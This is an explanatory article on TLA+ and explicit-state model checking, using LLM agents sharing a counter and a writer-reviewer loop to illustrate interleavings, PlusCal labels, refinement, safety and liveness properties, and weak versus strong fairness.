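# TLA+ and explicit-state model checking for concurrent systems and AI agent designs

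## What problem do TLA+ and model checking address?

TLA+ is a mathematical language for describing how a concurrent system, meaning one whose parts act during overlapping stretches of time, may behave. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed it, and engineers use it mostly to find errors in a design before they write the code. A model checker is a program that takes such a description and searches everything the system could do for a violation of a stated requirement. Both exist because the result of a concurrent system can depend on the order in which its parts take their steps, and the designer usually does not control that order.

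Even a very small system has this difficulty. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as searching the web or editing a file, in a loop. Suppose two agents, A and B, share a count of finished tasks, which starts at 0. Each agent finishes one task, reads the count, and writes back the number it read plus one. Since each agent reads before it writes, the two reads and two writes can occur in six orders.

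| Order of the four steps | Final count |
|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1 |

The last four orders lose an update. In each, both agents read 0 before either writes, so both write 1 and a finished task disappears from the record. Each agent follows its instructions, and no error message appears. Programmers call each order an interleaving.

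### Why testing misses the bad orders

Interleavings multiply quickly. Take n processes of k steps each. If nothing constrained the nk steps, they could occur in (nk)! orders. But every process takes its own steps in a fixed sequence, so only one of the k! arrangements of its steps is possible, and the total shrinks by a factor of k! for each process. That leaves

(nk)! / (k!)^n

orders. For two agents of two steps this is 24 / 4 = 6, as in the table. For three agents of ten steps it is about 5.55 trillion. Bindal, Bansal and Lal (2012), in *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, give the figure for two threads (strands of execution inside one program) of 100 steps each, which is around 10^59. The formula assumes that no process ever has to wait for another. Waiting rules out some orders, while any point where a process may do one of several things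 adds more histories.

Each test run follows one interleaving. At a thousand runs a second, with no repeats, testing every interleaving of the three agents would take about 176 years. Real tests do repeat interleavings, because the same machine under the same load tends to schedule work similarly. The traditional remedy is stress testing, where engineers run the software under heavy load in the hope of triggering unusual interleavings. Musuvathi and Qadeer, in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, point out that even after days of stress testing, nobody knows what fraction of the interleavings has been covered, and that the fraction is probably very low.

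The errors need not be complicated. Musuvathi and Qadeer built tools that steer a program through its interleavings, starting with those that interrupt running threads the fewest times. They found nine previously unknown bugs in their benchmark programs, each requiring at most two interruptions. The lost update above needs only one, but it has to fall between a read and a write.

At large scale, rare orderings of events occur regularly. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 article by engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing company (AWS), attributes part of the problem to human intuition, which is poor at judging "extremely rare" combinations of events. Their storage service, S3, was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, something that happens once in a billion requests happens about every fifteen minutes. The engineers add that many of the worst bugs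 are design errors, in which the code does what the designers intended but the designers overlooked a case.

An AWS outage in October 2025 followed the same pattern as the two agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three independent copies of a program that publish the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. Each copy picks up a plan, checks once that it is newer than the last one applied, and then works through a list of updates. On 19 October, one copy was unusually delayed after its check, while a second applied a much newer plan. The slow copy's check was now out of date, so it overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the regional service. The automation could not repair the damage without human operators.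 DynamoDB's own errors lasted nearly three hours, and the resulting failures in other services continued into the next afternoon.

A lock that lets only one agent at a time read and write the shared count works when there is a single count. With two shared files, agent A may take the first lock and wait for the second while agent B holds the second and waits for the first. This is a deadlock, in which no step is possible although the work is unfinished. In *TraceFix*, a study that applies model checking to groups of LLM agents, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that poorly specified locking replaces one kind of failure with another. A protocol can succeed in every observed run and still deadlock when steps happen in an untested order.

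### What a model checker does

A model checker searches systematically for a bad order instead of waiting for one to occur, and it needs a precise description of the system to do so. A *state* assigns a value to every variable at one moment. In the example, the variables are the count, the number each agent has read, and how far each agent has got. A *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states that represents one possible history of the system. If a history finishes, its last state repeats forever. A *specification* is a formula that is true of exactly the behaviours the system is allowed to have, so a single specification of the two agents covers all six orders.

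The *model* is the specification plus limits that keep the search finite, such as allowing only two agents. The designer also states a requirement, here that the count equals 2 once both agents have finished. The checker explores the states the model can reach. If one of them breaks the requirement, the checker prints a counterexample trace, which lists in order the states leading to the failure.

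The search is feasible because different orders pass through the same states. The six orders in the table contain five states each, thirty in all, but only thirteen are distinct. If three agents take ten steps each, every agent is at one of eleven points (before its first step, after its first, and so on), which makes 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 combinations. If nothing else about the agents varied, the checker would have to examine 1,331 states instead of 5.55 trillion orders. Data and waiting messages increase the number of states. One protocol for seven agents that Xia and colleagues checked had 7.7 million, which is still a modest number for a computer to check.

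TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, visits states one at a time in this way. This is called *explicit-state* checking, and it can run out of memory or time when there are too many states.

*Symbolic* checking avoids listing states by encoding a whole set of possible states or histories as one logical formula. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. Any such values describe a violation, and if the solver shows that none exist, no violation occurs within the range the formula covers. Apalache, a symbolic checker for TLA+, has been available since 2022. *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs* (2015) applies the technique to a program closely related to the two-agent example, in which many threads share one memory location, and encodes all their interleavings in a single formula. The paper presents this program as a challenge problem because the explosion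 can return inside the solver: the proofs that DPLL(T), a common solver design, must construct for it grow exponentially.

Both kinds of checker, as engineers ordinarily use them on TLA+, cover a system of limited size, whereas a *proof* can cover every size at once. Lamport makes this distinction in Quanta Magazine's interview *How to Write Software With Mathematical Perfection*, adding that model checking tests all executions of a small instance, which may give enough confidence if the instance is large enough. Proofs require human labour. A proof tool can check each step, but somebody usually has to find the argument, and a failed attempt does not by itself show whether the design is wrong or the argument is incomplete. A counterexample trace from a model checker shows that the design is wrong, at least as modelled.

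The methods also work well together. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, used TLC to demonstrate four kinds of failure in models with two agents and at most four operations. Khan then used the proof tool Verus to show that programs for detecting those failures match their formal definitions.

### Where the method came from

In 1977 Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic to state what a program must do over its whole run. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. At the start of the 1980s two pairs of researchers, Edmund Clarke with E. Allen Emerson and Jean-Pierre Queille with Joseph Sifakis, showed how to check such statements automatically for a system with finitely many states. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for founding the field of model checking. At Bell Labs, Gerard Holzmann and colleagues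 began work in 1980 on the checker that became SPIN, and they made it freely available in 1991. Like TLC, SPIN searches explicit states.

Lamport came to the subject through the problem of writing specifications. In *The Specification Language TLA* (2016), he recalls that Pnueli's logic seemed clearly right to him for simple "eventually" requirements. He lost faith in specifying an entire system as a list of such requirements after watching colleagues spend days on a simple first-in, first-out queue, arguing over whether their list was complete. His alternative was to describe a system by its possible starting states and steps, and to express those steps directly in the logic. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1994) did this by allowing *actions* in temporal formulas. An action relates the state before a step to the state after it. For example, x' = x + 1 means that the next value of x is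 its current value plus one.

TLA+, a full language built on that logic, followed in 1999. Lamport wrote the first paper on TLC with Yuan Yu and Panagiotis Manolios. In *My Papers About TLA and TLA+*, he dates it to 5 March 1999 and credits Yu with most of the program. In an early use, TLC found errors in a Compaq multiprocessor's cache-coherence protocol, the rules that keep several processors' copies of the same memory in agreement. PlusCal, a notation that resembles program code and translates automatically into TLA+, was introduced in 2009 for engineers who found the mathematics intimidating.

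### Why AI agents belong here

A single agent working alone raises few of these problems. An *agent system* consists of several agents and whatever they share, such as files, a memory store, message channels or tools. Khan describes each operation in such a system as three phases: the agent reads some of the shared data, the LLM generates a plan from it, and the agent writes its results back. Between the read and the write, other agents may change the data the plan depends on. The shared counter has the same gap between its read and its write, but here the gap is longer.

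A longer pause between reading and writing makes a race more likely. Suppose two programs start at independent random moments within the same minute, and each takes a millisecond between reading and writing. Both will read before either writes in about one run in 30,000. According to Khan, an LLM's generation phase lasts from seconds to minutes. With a pause of twenty seconds, the same calculation gives five runs in nine. A race that might go unnoticed for years in ordinary software can therefore appear within hours in an agent system. Khan reproduced a silent lost update of this kind in deer-flow, an agent application from the Chinese company ByteDance. Longer exchanges, in which agents hand work to one another and wait for replies, still have rare orderings of events that testing will miss.

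Xia and colleagues note that using a central workflow engine to decide which agent acts when gives up concurrency but avoids many of these hazards by construction. Agents that run independently and exchange messages have no central coordinator, and their next actions also depend on unpredictable LLM output. A model can leave the choice of action open. If a reviewing agent might either approve a draft or ask for changes, TLC tries both branches against every order of the other agents' steps, even if the actual LLM would approve nearly every time.

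## How is a concurrent system written down in TLA+?

Most of a TLA+ specification is ordinary logic and set theory, and the formula for the whole system usually has this form:

```
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
```

`Init` is true of the permitted starting states, and `Next` is true of the permitted steps. The symbol `[]` means "always", and `vars` stands for all the system's variables. The formula is true of a behaviour if the first state satisfies `Init` and every step either satisfies `Next` or leaves all the variables unchanged. To also require that the system keeps making progress, a designer adds a fairness condition to the end of the formula.

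`Next` is an action, so its plain variables refer to the state before a step and its primed variables to the state after. The action `x' = x + 1` resembles the program statement `x := x + 1`, but it is an equation. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* points out that subtracting the same thing from both sides of an equation gives another equation, but doing so to an assignment gives nonsense. An equation also constrains only the variables that appear in it, which explains some of the unusual notation below.

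### The two agents in full

Engineers type TLA+ in plain characters.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `==` | equals by definition |
| `/\` and `\/` | and, or |
| `\in` and `\notin` | is, or is not, an element of |
| `\A` and `\E` | for all, there exists |
| `=>` | implies |
| `<<x, y>>` | the ordered pair of x and y (longer lists work the same way) |

Here is the specification of the two agents that share a count of finished tasks.

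```
---------------- MODULE Counter ----------------
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANT Agents
VARIABLES x, local, pc
vars == <<x, local, pc>>

Init == /\ x = 0
        /\ local = [a \in Agents |-> 0]
        /\ pc = [a \in Agents |-> "read"]

Read(a) == /\ pc[a] = "read"
           /\ local' = [local EXCEPT ![a] = x]
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "write"]
           /\ UNCHANGED x

Write(a) == /\ pc[a] = "write"
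            /\ x' = local[a] + 1
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "done"]
            /\ UNCHANGED local

Terminating == /\ \A a \in Agents : pc[a] = "done"
               /\ UNCHANGED vars

Next == \/ \E a \in Agents : Read(a) \/ Write(a)
        \/ Terminating

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
================================================
```

The first and last lines open and close a module, the unit in which TLA+ text is organised. `EXTENDS Naturals` imports the natural numbers and their arithmetic, because even `+` is not built into the language. `CONSTANT Agents` declares a set that stays the same throughout a behaviour. The three variables are the shared count `x`, the number `local[a]` that agent a has read, and `pc[a]` (short for "program counter"), which marks how far agent a has got. A formula has no order of execution, so without `pc` nothing would stop an agent from writing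 before it had read. The next line groups the three variables under the name `vars`.

`Init` lists conditions that must all hold at the start. The count starts at 0. The expression `[a \in Agents |-> 0]` is a function that assigns 0 to every agent, which a programmer would call an array. The last line of `Init` places every agent at "read".

`Read(a)` describes a step in which agent a reads. Its first line contains no primes, so it is a condition on the state before the step, called the action's *guard*. An action is *enabled* in the states where it can occur. The second line copies `x` into `local[a]`, the third moves the agent on to "write", and the fourth is short for `x' = x`.

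A newcomer would probably write the second line as `local'[a] = x`. In *Labels and the Translation*, a page of his PlusCal tutorial, Lamport expects almost every reader to make this mistake. The equation specifies the new value for agent a but not for the other agent, so B's number could change to 42 while A was reading. The expression `[local EXCEPT ![a] = x]` specifies every entry, because it means the old function with only the entry for a replaced. `UNCHANGED` is necessary for the same reason. Without it, a read could also set the count to any value.

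`Write(a)` has the same structure. Its guard requires the agent to be at "write". The new count is one more than the number the agent read earlier, the agent moves to "done", and `local` keeps its value.

Substituting values shows whether a particular step is allowed. Suppose both agents have read 0 and B has already written, so `x` is 1, `local["A"]` is 0 and A is at "write". If A's write leaves `x` at 1, the guard becomes "write" = "write" and the second line becomes 1 = 0 + 1. If A also moves to "done" and nothing else changes, every line is true, so the specification allows this step, which is the lost update.

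`Next` is true of a step if some agent reads, or some agent writes, or the finished system stays as it is. When both agents can move, a step by either one satisfies `Next`, so the formula allows all six orders without listing them. *Formal Concurrency*, an MIT course handout, gives this form as the most general way to describe a concurrent system. The system is an "or" of atomic (indivisible) actions, and one enabled action occurs at each step. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) calls the same program Increment and points out that with N processes the final count can be any number from 1 to N.

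`Terminating` lets the system take a step that changes nothing once both agents have finished. Without it, no step would be possible after the last read or write, and TLC would report a deadlock. Lamport's *The PlusCal Algorithm Language* (2009) describes termination as just a deadlock that the designer wants. For simple examples, the lecture notes *Week 06* also mention switching off TLC's deadlock check, although TLC would then miss real deadlocks too.

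### Why steps that change nothing are allowed

`[Next]_vars` abbreviates `Next \/ (vars' = vars)`. A step that leaves all the variables unchanged is a *stuttering step*. Because `Spec` allows stuttering steps, the variables could stay unchanged after the agents finish even without `Terminating`. `Terminating` affects only TLC's deadlock check.

Clocks illustrate why TLA+ allows stuttering steps. Suppose a specification of an hour clock requires the hour to advance at every step. A clock that also shows minutes should satisfy it, since its hour display behaves properly, but that clock changes the hour only on every sixtieth step. *The Specification Language TLA* solves this by allowing stuttering steps between changes of the hour. In *Stuttering Steps*, Lamport compares a behaviour to the frames of a video. A faster camera shows some states in several frames, but the result is still a valid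 video of the same system.

In TLA+ a state assigns values to every possible variable, including ones the specification never mentions. If the two agents also kept a log, a step that only added a line to the log would be a stuttering step of `Spec`. A specification that forbade stuttering would not hold for any system with a log, even if its agents counted correctly.

Because `Spec` allows stuttering, it is also true of a behaviour in which the system stutters for ever and neither agent ever reads. `Spec` limits which steps the agents may take, and only a fairness condition requires them to act. Lamport considers this separation an advantage. Designers often do not want to require a concurrent system to act merely because it can, and he finds that people reason differently about what a system may do and what it must do.

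### PlusCal and the size of a step

Here is the same example in PlusCal.

```
--algorithm Counter {
  variables x = 0;
  process (Agent \in Agents)
    variable local = 0;
  {
    read:  local := x;
    write: x := local + 1;
  }
}
```

The algorithm is written in a comment inside a TLA+ module, and a translator inserts the corresponding `Init`, `Next` and `Spec` below it. The second line declares the shared count. The `process` line creates one process for each element of `Agents`, and the line after it gives each process its own `local`. The words before the colons are labels, and the translator turns each labelled piece of code into an action. It also supplies `pc`, the `EXCEPT` expressions and the `UNCHANGED` lines, and uses "Done" to mark the end of a process.

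A step runs from one label to the next, and no other process can act in between. The labels therefore fix how finely the processes can interleave. Suppose the engineer puts both statements under one label:

```
    update: local := x;
            x := local + 1;
```

The translation now contains `x' = local'[self] + 1`, where `self` is the process taking the step and `local'[self]` equals `x`. Each agent adds one to the current count in a single step, so the final count is always 2. TLC would report no errors in this model, even though the real agents would still lose updates.

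When a translator chooses the steps, it makes them as large as it can, so Lamport has his readers place the labels that mark where each step begins. In one of his exercises, a short loop that computes the square of 2 takes three steps with one label, five with two and seven with three.

The right number of labels depends on the system. If the shared store offers a single operation that adds one, one label describes it correctly. An agent that reads the count, waits for an LLM and then writes back needs at least two. A third label for the LLM's generation phase would give the checker more orders to explore but produce no new final counts, because the agent doesn't read or write shared data during that phase.

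PlusCal expresses a guard as `await`. An agent can take a lock by executing `await lock = "free"; lock := self` under one label. With a label between the two statements, both agents could pass the test before either took the lock, and the lock would have the same race as the counter.

Since a step is a formula, it cannot happen halfway. Lamport gives the example `x := x - 1; await x >= 0` in a state where `x` is 0. The TLA+ translation requires both `x' = x - 1` and `x' >= 0`, which is impossible in that state, so the process waits with `x` still at 0. A programmer might instead expect the process to subtract 1 and then wait.

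PlusCal suits short algorithms. The longest one Lamport had written in it by 2009 was about 500 lines, and he expected the language to work poorly beyond one or two thousand. In his 2025 book, he writes that he often finds PlusCal easier to write than TLA+, although he reasons about its TLA+ translation. He adds that most distributed algorithms are easier to write directly in TLA+.

### Crashes, lost messages and users

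Agents also depend on things outside their own code. A machine may fail, a network may drop a message, or a user may type something unexpected. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* treats the system and its surroundings as one closed system, so these events are steps in the same specification. The designer does not specify which of them occur.

PlusCal's `either`/`or` offers a choice between pieces of code. An agent that might crash before writing could look like this, where `skip` does nothing:

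```
    write: either { x := local + 1 }
           or     { skip };
```

This version has a flaw. A crashed agent ends at "Done", exactly like one that has finished, so any requirement about finished agents would apply to it too. In TLA+ the designer can give the crash an action and a `pc` value of its own:

```
Crash(a) == /\ pc[a] = "write"
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "crashed"]
            /\ UNCHANGED <<x, local>>
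```

`Next` then needs `Crash(a)` as a third possibility beside reading and writing, and `Terminating` has to accept crashed agents as well as finished ones.

Lamport models lost messages using the alternating bit protocol. The sender attaches a 0 or a 1 to each message and keeps resending it until the receiver returns the same bit. The two channels are lists of messages in transit. Lamport adds a third process, LoseMsg, whose only step is to delete any one message from either channel. This process covers every pattern of loss, including no loss, because it is never required to take a step.

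PlusCal's `with` chooses a value from a set. The choice could represent a user's input, or an LLM's decision to approve a draft or send it back. In TLA+, a choice and its consequences belong to one step, and choices that would make the step impossible do not count. For example, a step that picks `i` from {1, 2} and then waits for `i` to equal 2 cannot get stuck by picking 1, because its translation only requires that some `i` in the set equals 2. A programmer might expect it to get stuck if they imagine a running program that first picks `i` and then waits.

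None of these choices has a probability. Lamport lists random algorithms as one source of nondeterminism and notes that his method cannot distinguish a random choice from a user's choice. A specification can therefore show that two agents may lose an update, but not how often they will.

The specification also covers only the events that somebody wrote into it. The `Crash` action above lets an agent stop after reading, but never lets it restart and write a second time. If the real agents do restart, TLC will not find the resulting errors. Lamport calls unanticipated behaviour of the environment a serious source of errors in concurrent programs. He argues that describing the environment helps because it reveals which questions to ask about the operating system or anything else the program depends on.

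### Constants and the configuration file

The module never fixes who the agents are, so it describes any number of them. TLC needs a definite set, which it takes from a separate configuration file:

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
CONSTANT Agents = {"A", "B"}
```

The first line identifies the formula that describes the system, and the second sets the constant's value. Further lines list the requirements to check. To try three agents, the engineer adds "C" to the set without changing the module.

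That small edit can make checking take much longer. Lamport reports checking an algorithm that keeps any two processes from using a shared resource at once. On his 2009 computer, TLC took about 15 seconds with three processes and 15 minutes with four.

Fixing the constants does not always make a model finite. In the alternating bit protocol, the sender can resend faster than messages arrive, so the lists of messages in transit can grow without limit. Lamport gave TLC a constraint that stopped exploration once the sender had chosen four messages or a channel held five. With three possible message values, the check took 7.5 seconds, and its result applies only within those limits.

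### When one specification implements another

A designer can also write a second, simpler specification that states what the system should do. In the simpler version for the agents, each agent finishes its task and adds one to the count in a single step, with no separate read or write.

```
------------- MODULE AtomicCounter -------------
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANT Agents
VARIABLES x, finished

Init == x = 0 /\ finished = {}

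Finish(a) == /\ a \notin finished
             /\ x' = x + 1
             /\ finished' = finished \cup {a}

Next == \E a \in Agents : Finish(a)
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_<<x, finished>>
================================================
```

Here `finished` is the set of agents that are done, `{}` is the empty set, and `\cup {a}` adds a to a set. The detailed specification *refines*, or implements, the simple one if every behaviour that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Both are formulas, so this is ordinary logical implication. The only complication is that `Counter` has no variable called `finished`. The designer has to supply an expression for it, called a *refinement mapping*, by adding two lines to `Counter`:

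```
Abs == INSTANCE AtomicCounter
         WITH finished <- {a \in Agents : pc[a] = "done"}
THEOREM Spec => Abs!Spec
```

`INSTANCE` imports the simple specification and replaces `finished` with the set of agents at "done". The last line is the claim that `Counter` refines that specification.

If A reads and writes before B reads, each read leaves `x` and the set of finished agents unchanged, so it is a stuttering step in `AtomicCounter`. Each write raises `x` by one and adds an agent to the set, so it is a `Finish` step. But if both agents read before either writes, the second write adds an agent to the set and leaves `x` at 1, which `AtomicCounter` does not allow. The claimed theorem is therefore false, and TLC can report the order of steps that violates it. If each agent held a lock from before its read until after its write, every write would raise `x` by one, and the theorem would hold.

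Stuttering is essential here because the detailed system nearly always takes more steps than the simple one. In an example from Lamport's 2025 book, a program that adds two numbers digit by digit refines one that adds them in a single step. The mapping converts lists of digits into numbers. Of the steps that change the detailed program's state, all but one correspond to stuttering steps of the simple program.

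*Week 06* gives the example of a variant of the alternating bit protocol in which the network corrupts messages instead of losing them. The mapping erases corrupted messages from the channels, so corrupting a message in the variant corresponds to losing it in the original protocol.

Refinement also lets a designer reuse results. If a condition holds in every reachable state of the simple specification, then after the same substitution it holds in every reachable state of any specification that refines it. In his book, Lamport uses refinement to derive Paxos, a widely used algorithm by which several computers agree on a value. He starts from a short statement of what agreement means, refines it into a voting algorithm that is not yet distributed, and then refines that into Paxos.

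Agents that never did anything would also trivially satisfy `AtomicCounter`, because all their steps would be stuttering steps. To exclude them, we must also require that the agents eventually finish.

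## What are safety and liveness properties, and how are they stated?

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) named two kinds of requirement. A *safety* property states that something will not happen, and a *liveness* property states that something must happen. For the two agents, "the final count is never wrong" is a safety property and "both agents eventually finish" is a liveness property.

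The distinction between safety and liveness generalises one from Robert Floyd's work in 1967. He showed how to prove that a sequential program never stops with a wrong answer, and that it does stop. Few concurrent programs are supposed to stop, so Lamport needed broader categories. He took the names "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, an earlier way of describing concurrent systems, where they have somewhat similar meanings.

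### The exact definitions

A *property* is a condition that is true or false of a single behaviour. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) precisely defines safety and liveness by what a finite prefix of a behaviour (its first *n* states) can show about whether a property holds.

- P is a safety property if every behaviour that violates P has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair.
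- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies P.

If both agents have finished and the count is 1, the history already contains a wrong final count, whatever happens next. No finite prefix can violate "both agents eventually finish", however, because agent A may still finish even after a million states in which it has done nothing.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "both agents finish, and the count is then 2" combines the safety property that the agents never finish with a different count and the liveness property that they eventually finish. Alpern and Schneider proved that any property can be split in this way, so that a behaviour satisfies it exactly when it satisfies both the safety part and the liveness part. Their proof uses topology, but a direct argument is just as short.

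Given any property P, let S be true of a behaviour if each of its finite prefixes has some continuation that satisfies P. S is a safety property, because a behaviour that violates S has a prefix with no such continuation, and every other behaviour with that prefix violates S too. Let L be true of a behaviour if it satisfies P or violates S. A behaviour then satisfies P exactly when it satisfies both S and L.

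L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation that satisfies L. If some continuation of the prefix satisfies P, that continuation also satisfies L. If none does, every continuation violates S and therefore satisfies L.

In Lamport's example, P requires a counter to start at 0, go up by one at a time and eventually stop. S drops only the requirement that it stop, because the counter could still stop after any finite number of steps. L is true of every behaviour except those in which the counter starts at 0 and goes up by one forever.

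### Writing safety properties

The simplest safety property is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. For the two agents, it is:

```
Correct == (\A a \in Agents : pc[a] = "done") => x = 2
```

`Correct` requires the count to be 2 if every agent is done. The engineer adds `INVARIANT Correct` to the configuration file so that TLC checks `[]Correct`. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so `Correct` holds in every state where an agent is still working, and throughout any behaviour in which an agent never finishes. It fails only in the last state of each of the four orders that lose an update.

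Some requirements concern a step instead of a state. The formula `[][x' >= x]_x` requires that the count never go down. No condition on the count in a single state can express this, because 1 and 2 are both acceptable values and only the change from 2 to 1 is wrong. The two agents satisfy this formula even when they lose an update, but three agents can violate it, so an engineer who checked only two would miss the violation. If A reads 0 and pauses while B and then C finish, the count reaches 2, and A's write returns it to 1.

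Other requirements depend on what happened earlier. Lamport's example is that x must equal 1 before it can equal 2, which TLA formulas cannot state using x alone. The designer adds a variable that records whether x has ever been 1 and forbids any step that sets x to 2 while that variable is false. The same technique can express a rule that an agent may publish a document only after somebody has approved it.

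Freedom from deadlock is also a safety property, because a finite prefix is enough to reach a state from which no step is possible. `ENABLED A` is true in a state if an A step can occur from that state, so freedom from deadlock is the invariant `ENABLED Next`. In papers on mutual exclusion (keeping two processes from using a shared resource at once), "deadlock freedom" usually means the stronger requirement that if some process is waiting, some process eventually gets access. Lamport calls this a misuse of the term. The stronger requirement is a liveness property, and it also rules out *livelock*, in which steps go on for ever without progress.

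### Writing liveness properties

TLA+ builds liveness properties from `[]`, meaning "always", and `<>`, meaning "eventually".

| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `<>P` | P is true now or at some later time | An agent obtains the lock |
| `[]<>P` | P is true infinitely often | The lock keeps becoming free |
| `<>[]P` | From some time on, P stays true | An agent finishes and stays finished |
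| `P ~> Q` | Whenever P is true, Q is true then or later | A request leads to a reply |

`<>P` is short for "not always not P", and `P ~> Q` is short for `[](P => <>Q)`. Any string of `[]` and `<>`, however long, is equivalent to `[]`, `<>`, `[]<>` or `<>[]`.

A puzzle on the blog emptysqua.re uses "eventually always", written `<>[]` in TLA+. A can holds white and black beans. At each step someone removes two beans, then adds a white one if they match or a black one if they differ. Each step reduces the total by one, and the number of black beans either falls by two or stays the same. If the number of black beans starts odd, it stays odd, so the can must end with a single black bean. In TLA+ this is `(b % 2 = 1) => <>[](b = 1 /\ w = 0)`, where `b` and `w` are the numbers of black and white beans, and `b % 2` is the remainder when `b` is divided by 2.

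These formulas are easy to misread. `<>P` is true even if P holds for one state and never again. `P ~> Q` does not match replies to requests, so one reply can satisfy it for ten earlier requests. If each request needs its own reply, the formula has to name the request:

```
\A r \in Requests : (r \in sent) ~> (r \in answered)
```

Checking what a system eventually does finds real errors. Lamport concedes that a guarantee of eventual termination is useless in theory, because the program might take a billion years, but a program that never finishes won't finish in time. These checks also find errors in the specification, such as a mistake in `Next` that accidentally rules out the steps that would have violated a safety property.

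### Weak and strong fairness

`Spec` allows a behaviour to stutter for ever, so even "both agents eventually finish" fails at first. In an example from Learn TLA+'s *Temporal Properties*, a controller takes servers offline and brings them back. All the servers start online, and the property that the controller eventually takes one offline fails. TLC reports a violation in which the controller crashes and does nothing more.

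A fairness condition rules out such behaviours by assuming that steps which remain available eventually occur. TLA+ has two:

```
WF_v(A) == <>[](ENABLED <<A>>_v) => []<><<A>>_v
SF_v(A) == []<>(ENABLED <<A>>_v) => []<><<A>>_v
```

`<<A>>_v` means an A step that changes v, so a stuttering step does not count. *Weak fairness* (WF) requires that if A eventually stays enabled for ever, A steps occur infinitely often. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) explains this as meaning that the system cannot remain stuck for ever where it could take an A step but doesn't. *Strong fairness* (SF) requires A steps to occur infinitely often if A is enabled infinitely often, even if A is repeatedly disabled in between. Strong fairness implies weak fairness, because an action that stays enabled for ever is also enabled infinitely often.

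Weak fairness is enough for the agents that share a count:

```
FairSpec == Spec /\ \A a \in Agents : WF_vars(Read(a) \/ Write(a))
```

Once an agent can read or write, the other agent cannot disable that step. Every agent therefore finishes, although the count may still be wrong.

Locks can require a stronger assumption than weak fairness. Suppose several agents repeatedly compete for one lock. An agent can take the lock only while it is free, so a waiting agent's step is disabled each time another agent takes it. Weak fairness therefore allows one agent to wait forever while the others take turns. Lamport's remedy is to assume strong fairness for taking the lock and weak fairness for the other steps. A lock that serves agents in order of arrival would justify the strong fairness assumption.

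A specification can hide a deadlock if it makes the seemingly simpler assumption that any step that becomes possible, even briefly, eventually occurs. Lamport shows this with a faulty algorithm in which each of two processes, A and B, raises a flag, waits for the other's flag to be down, and then enters. If both raise their flags before either looks, they deadlock. When only A's flag is up, A can enter, so the assumption requires A to enter eventually. But if B raised its flag before A entered, A would never be able to enter, so the assumption prohibits B from raising its flag at that moment. The specification therefore rules out the deadlock even though the real processes can still reach it.

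Liveness conditions can together rule out finite prefixes, even though each one alone allows them all. Alpern and Schneider proved that if there are at least two possible states, any property, even a pure safety property, is the conjunction of two liveness properties. A fairness condition should be *machine closed*, which means that every finite prefix allowed by `Init /\ [][Next]_vars` can be extended to a behaviour that satisfies both that formula and the fairness condition. Weak and strong fairness on actions that are part of `Next` are always machine closed. *Aside from WF and SF?* (2025), a discussion among TLA+ users, explains that the simpler assumption may not be machine closed when each of two actions disables the other.

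### A reviewer who never approves

Suppose one agent writes a draft and another reviews it. The reviewer either approves the draft or sends it back for another rewrite.

```
Init     == status = "writing"
Submit   == status = "writing"   /\ status' = "submitted"
Approve  == status = "submitted" /\ status' = "approved"
SendBack == status = "submitted" /\ status' = "writing"
Finished == status = "approved"  /\ UNCHANGED status

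Next == Submit \/ Approve \/ SendBack \/ Finished
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_status
             /\ WF_status(Submit) /\ WF_status(Approve)
```

The requirement `<>(status = "approved")` fails because the status can alternate forever between "writing" and "submitted". `Approve` is enabled each time the draft is with the reviewer, but every rewrite disables it. Since it never stays enabled, weak fairness does not require an approval. Weak fairness on `Submit` holds too, because the writer keeps submitting. This is a livelock, and TLC prints it as a trace that ends in a loop.

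Replacing `WF_status(Approve)` with `SF_status(Approve)` makes the requirement true. In the endless loop, `Approve` is enabled infinitely often, so strong fairness requires an approval, which ends the loop. Weak fairness on `Submit` is still necessary, because otherwise the writer could stop after a rejection.

Strong fairness has to apply to `Approve` alone. If it applied to the reviewer's whole step, `Approve \/ SendBack`, the reviewer could satisfy it by sending back every draft. The assumption therefore covers both whether the reviewer responds and what the reviewer decides.

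*Week 06* uses strong fairness in a similar way for the alternating bit protocol. Sending a message makes receiving possible, and losing the message makes it impossible again. Strong fairness on receiving means assuming that the network does not lose every message forever. This assumption is defensible because no protocol can deliver anything over a network that loses every message.

The justification for this assumption is less clear for an LLM reviewer. It may be a modelling convenience. The designer may want to know whether a fault elsewhere in the system, such as a lost draft or a lock that nobody releases, could prevent approval. Assuming that the reviewer eventually approves lets TLC search for those faults without reporting endless rejection every time. The assumption may also have a factual basis, because if every review has at least some fixed positive chance of approval, whatever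 happened before, endless rejection has probability zero.

The other answer is that strong fairness on `Approve` comes close to assuming the conclusion in this small model, because it rules out the failure the designer should worry about. An LLM reviewer may repeat the same objection to every version or require a source that does not exist. Its chance of approving may then be zero, however often the writer resubmits.

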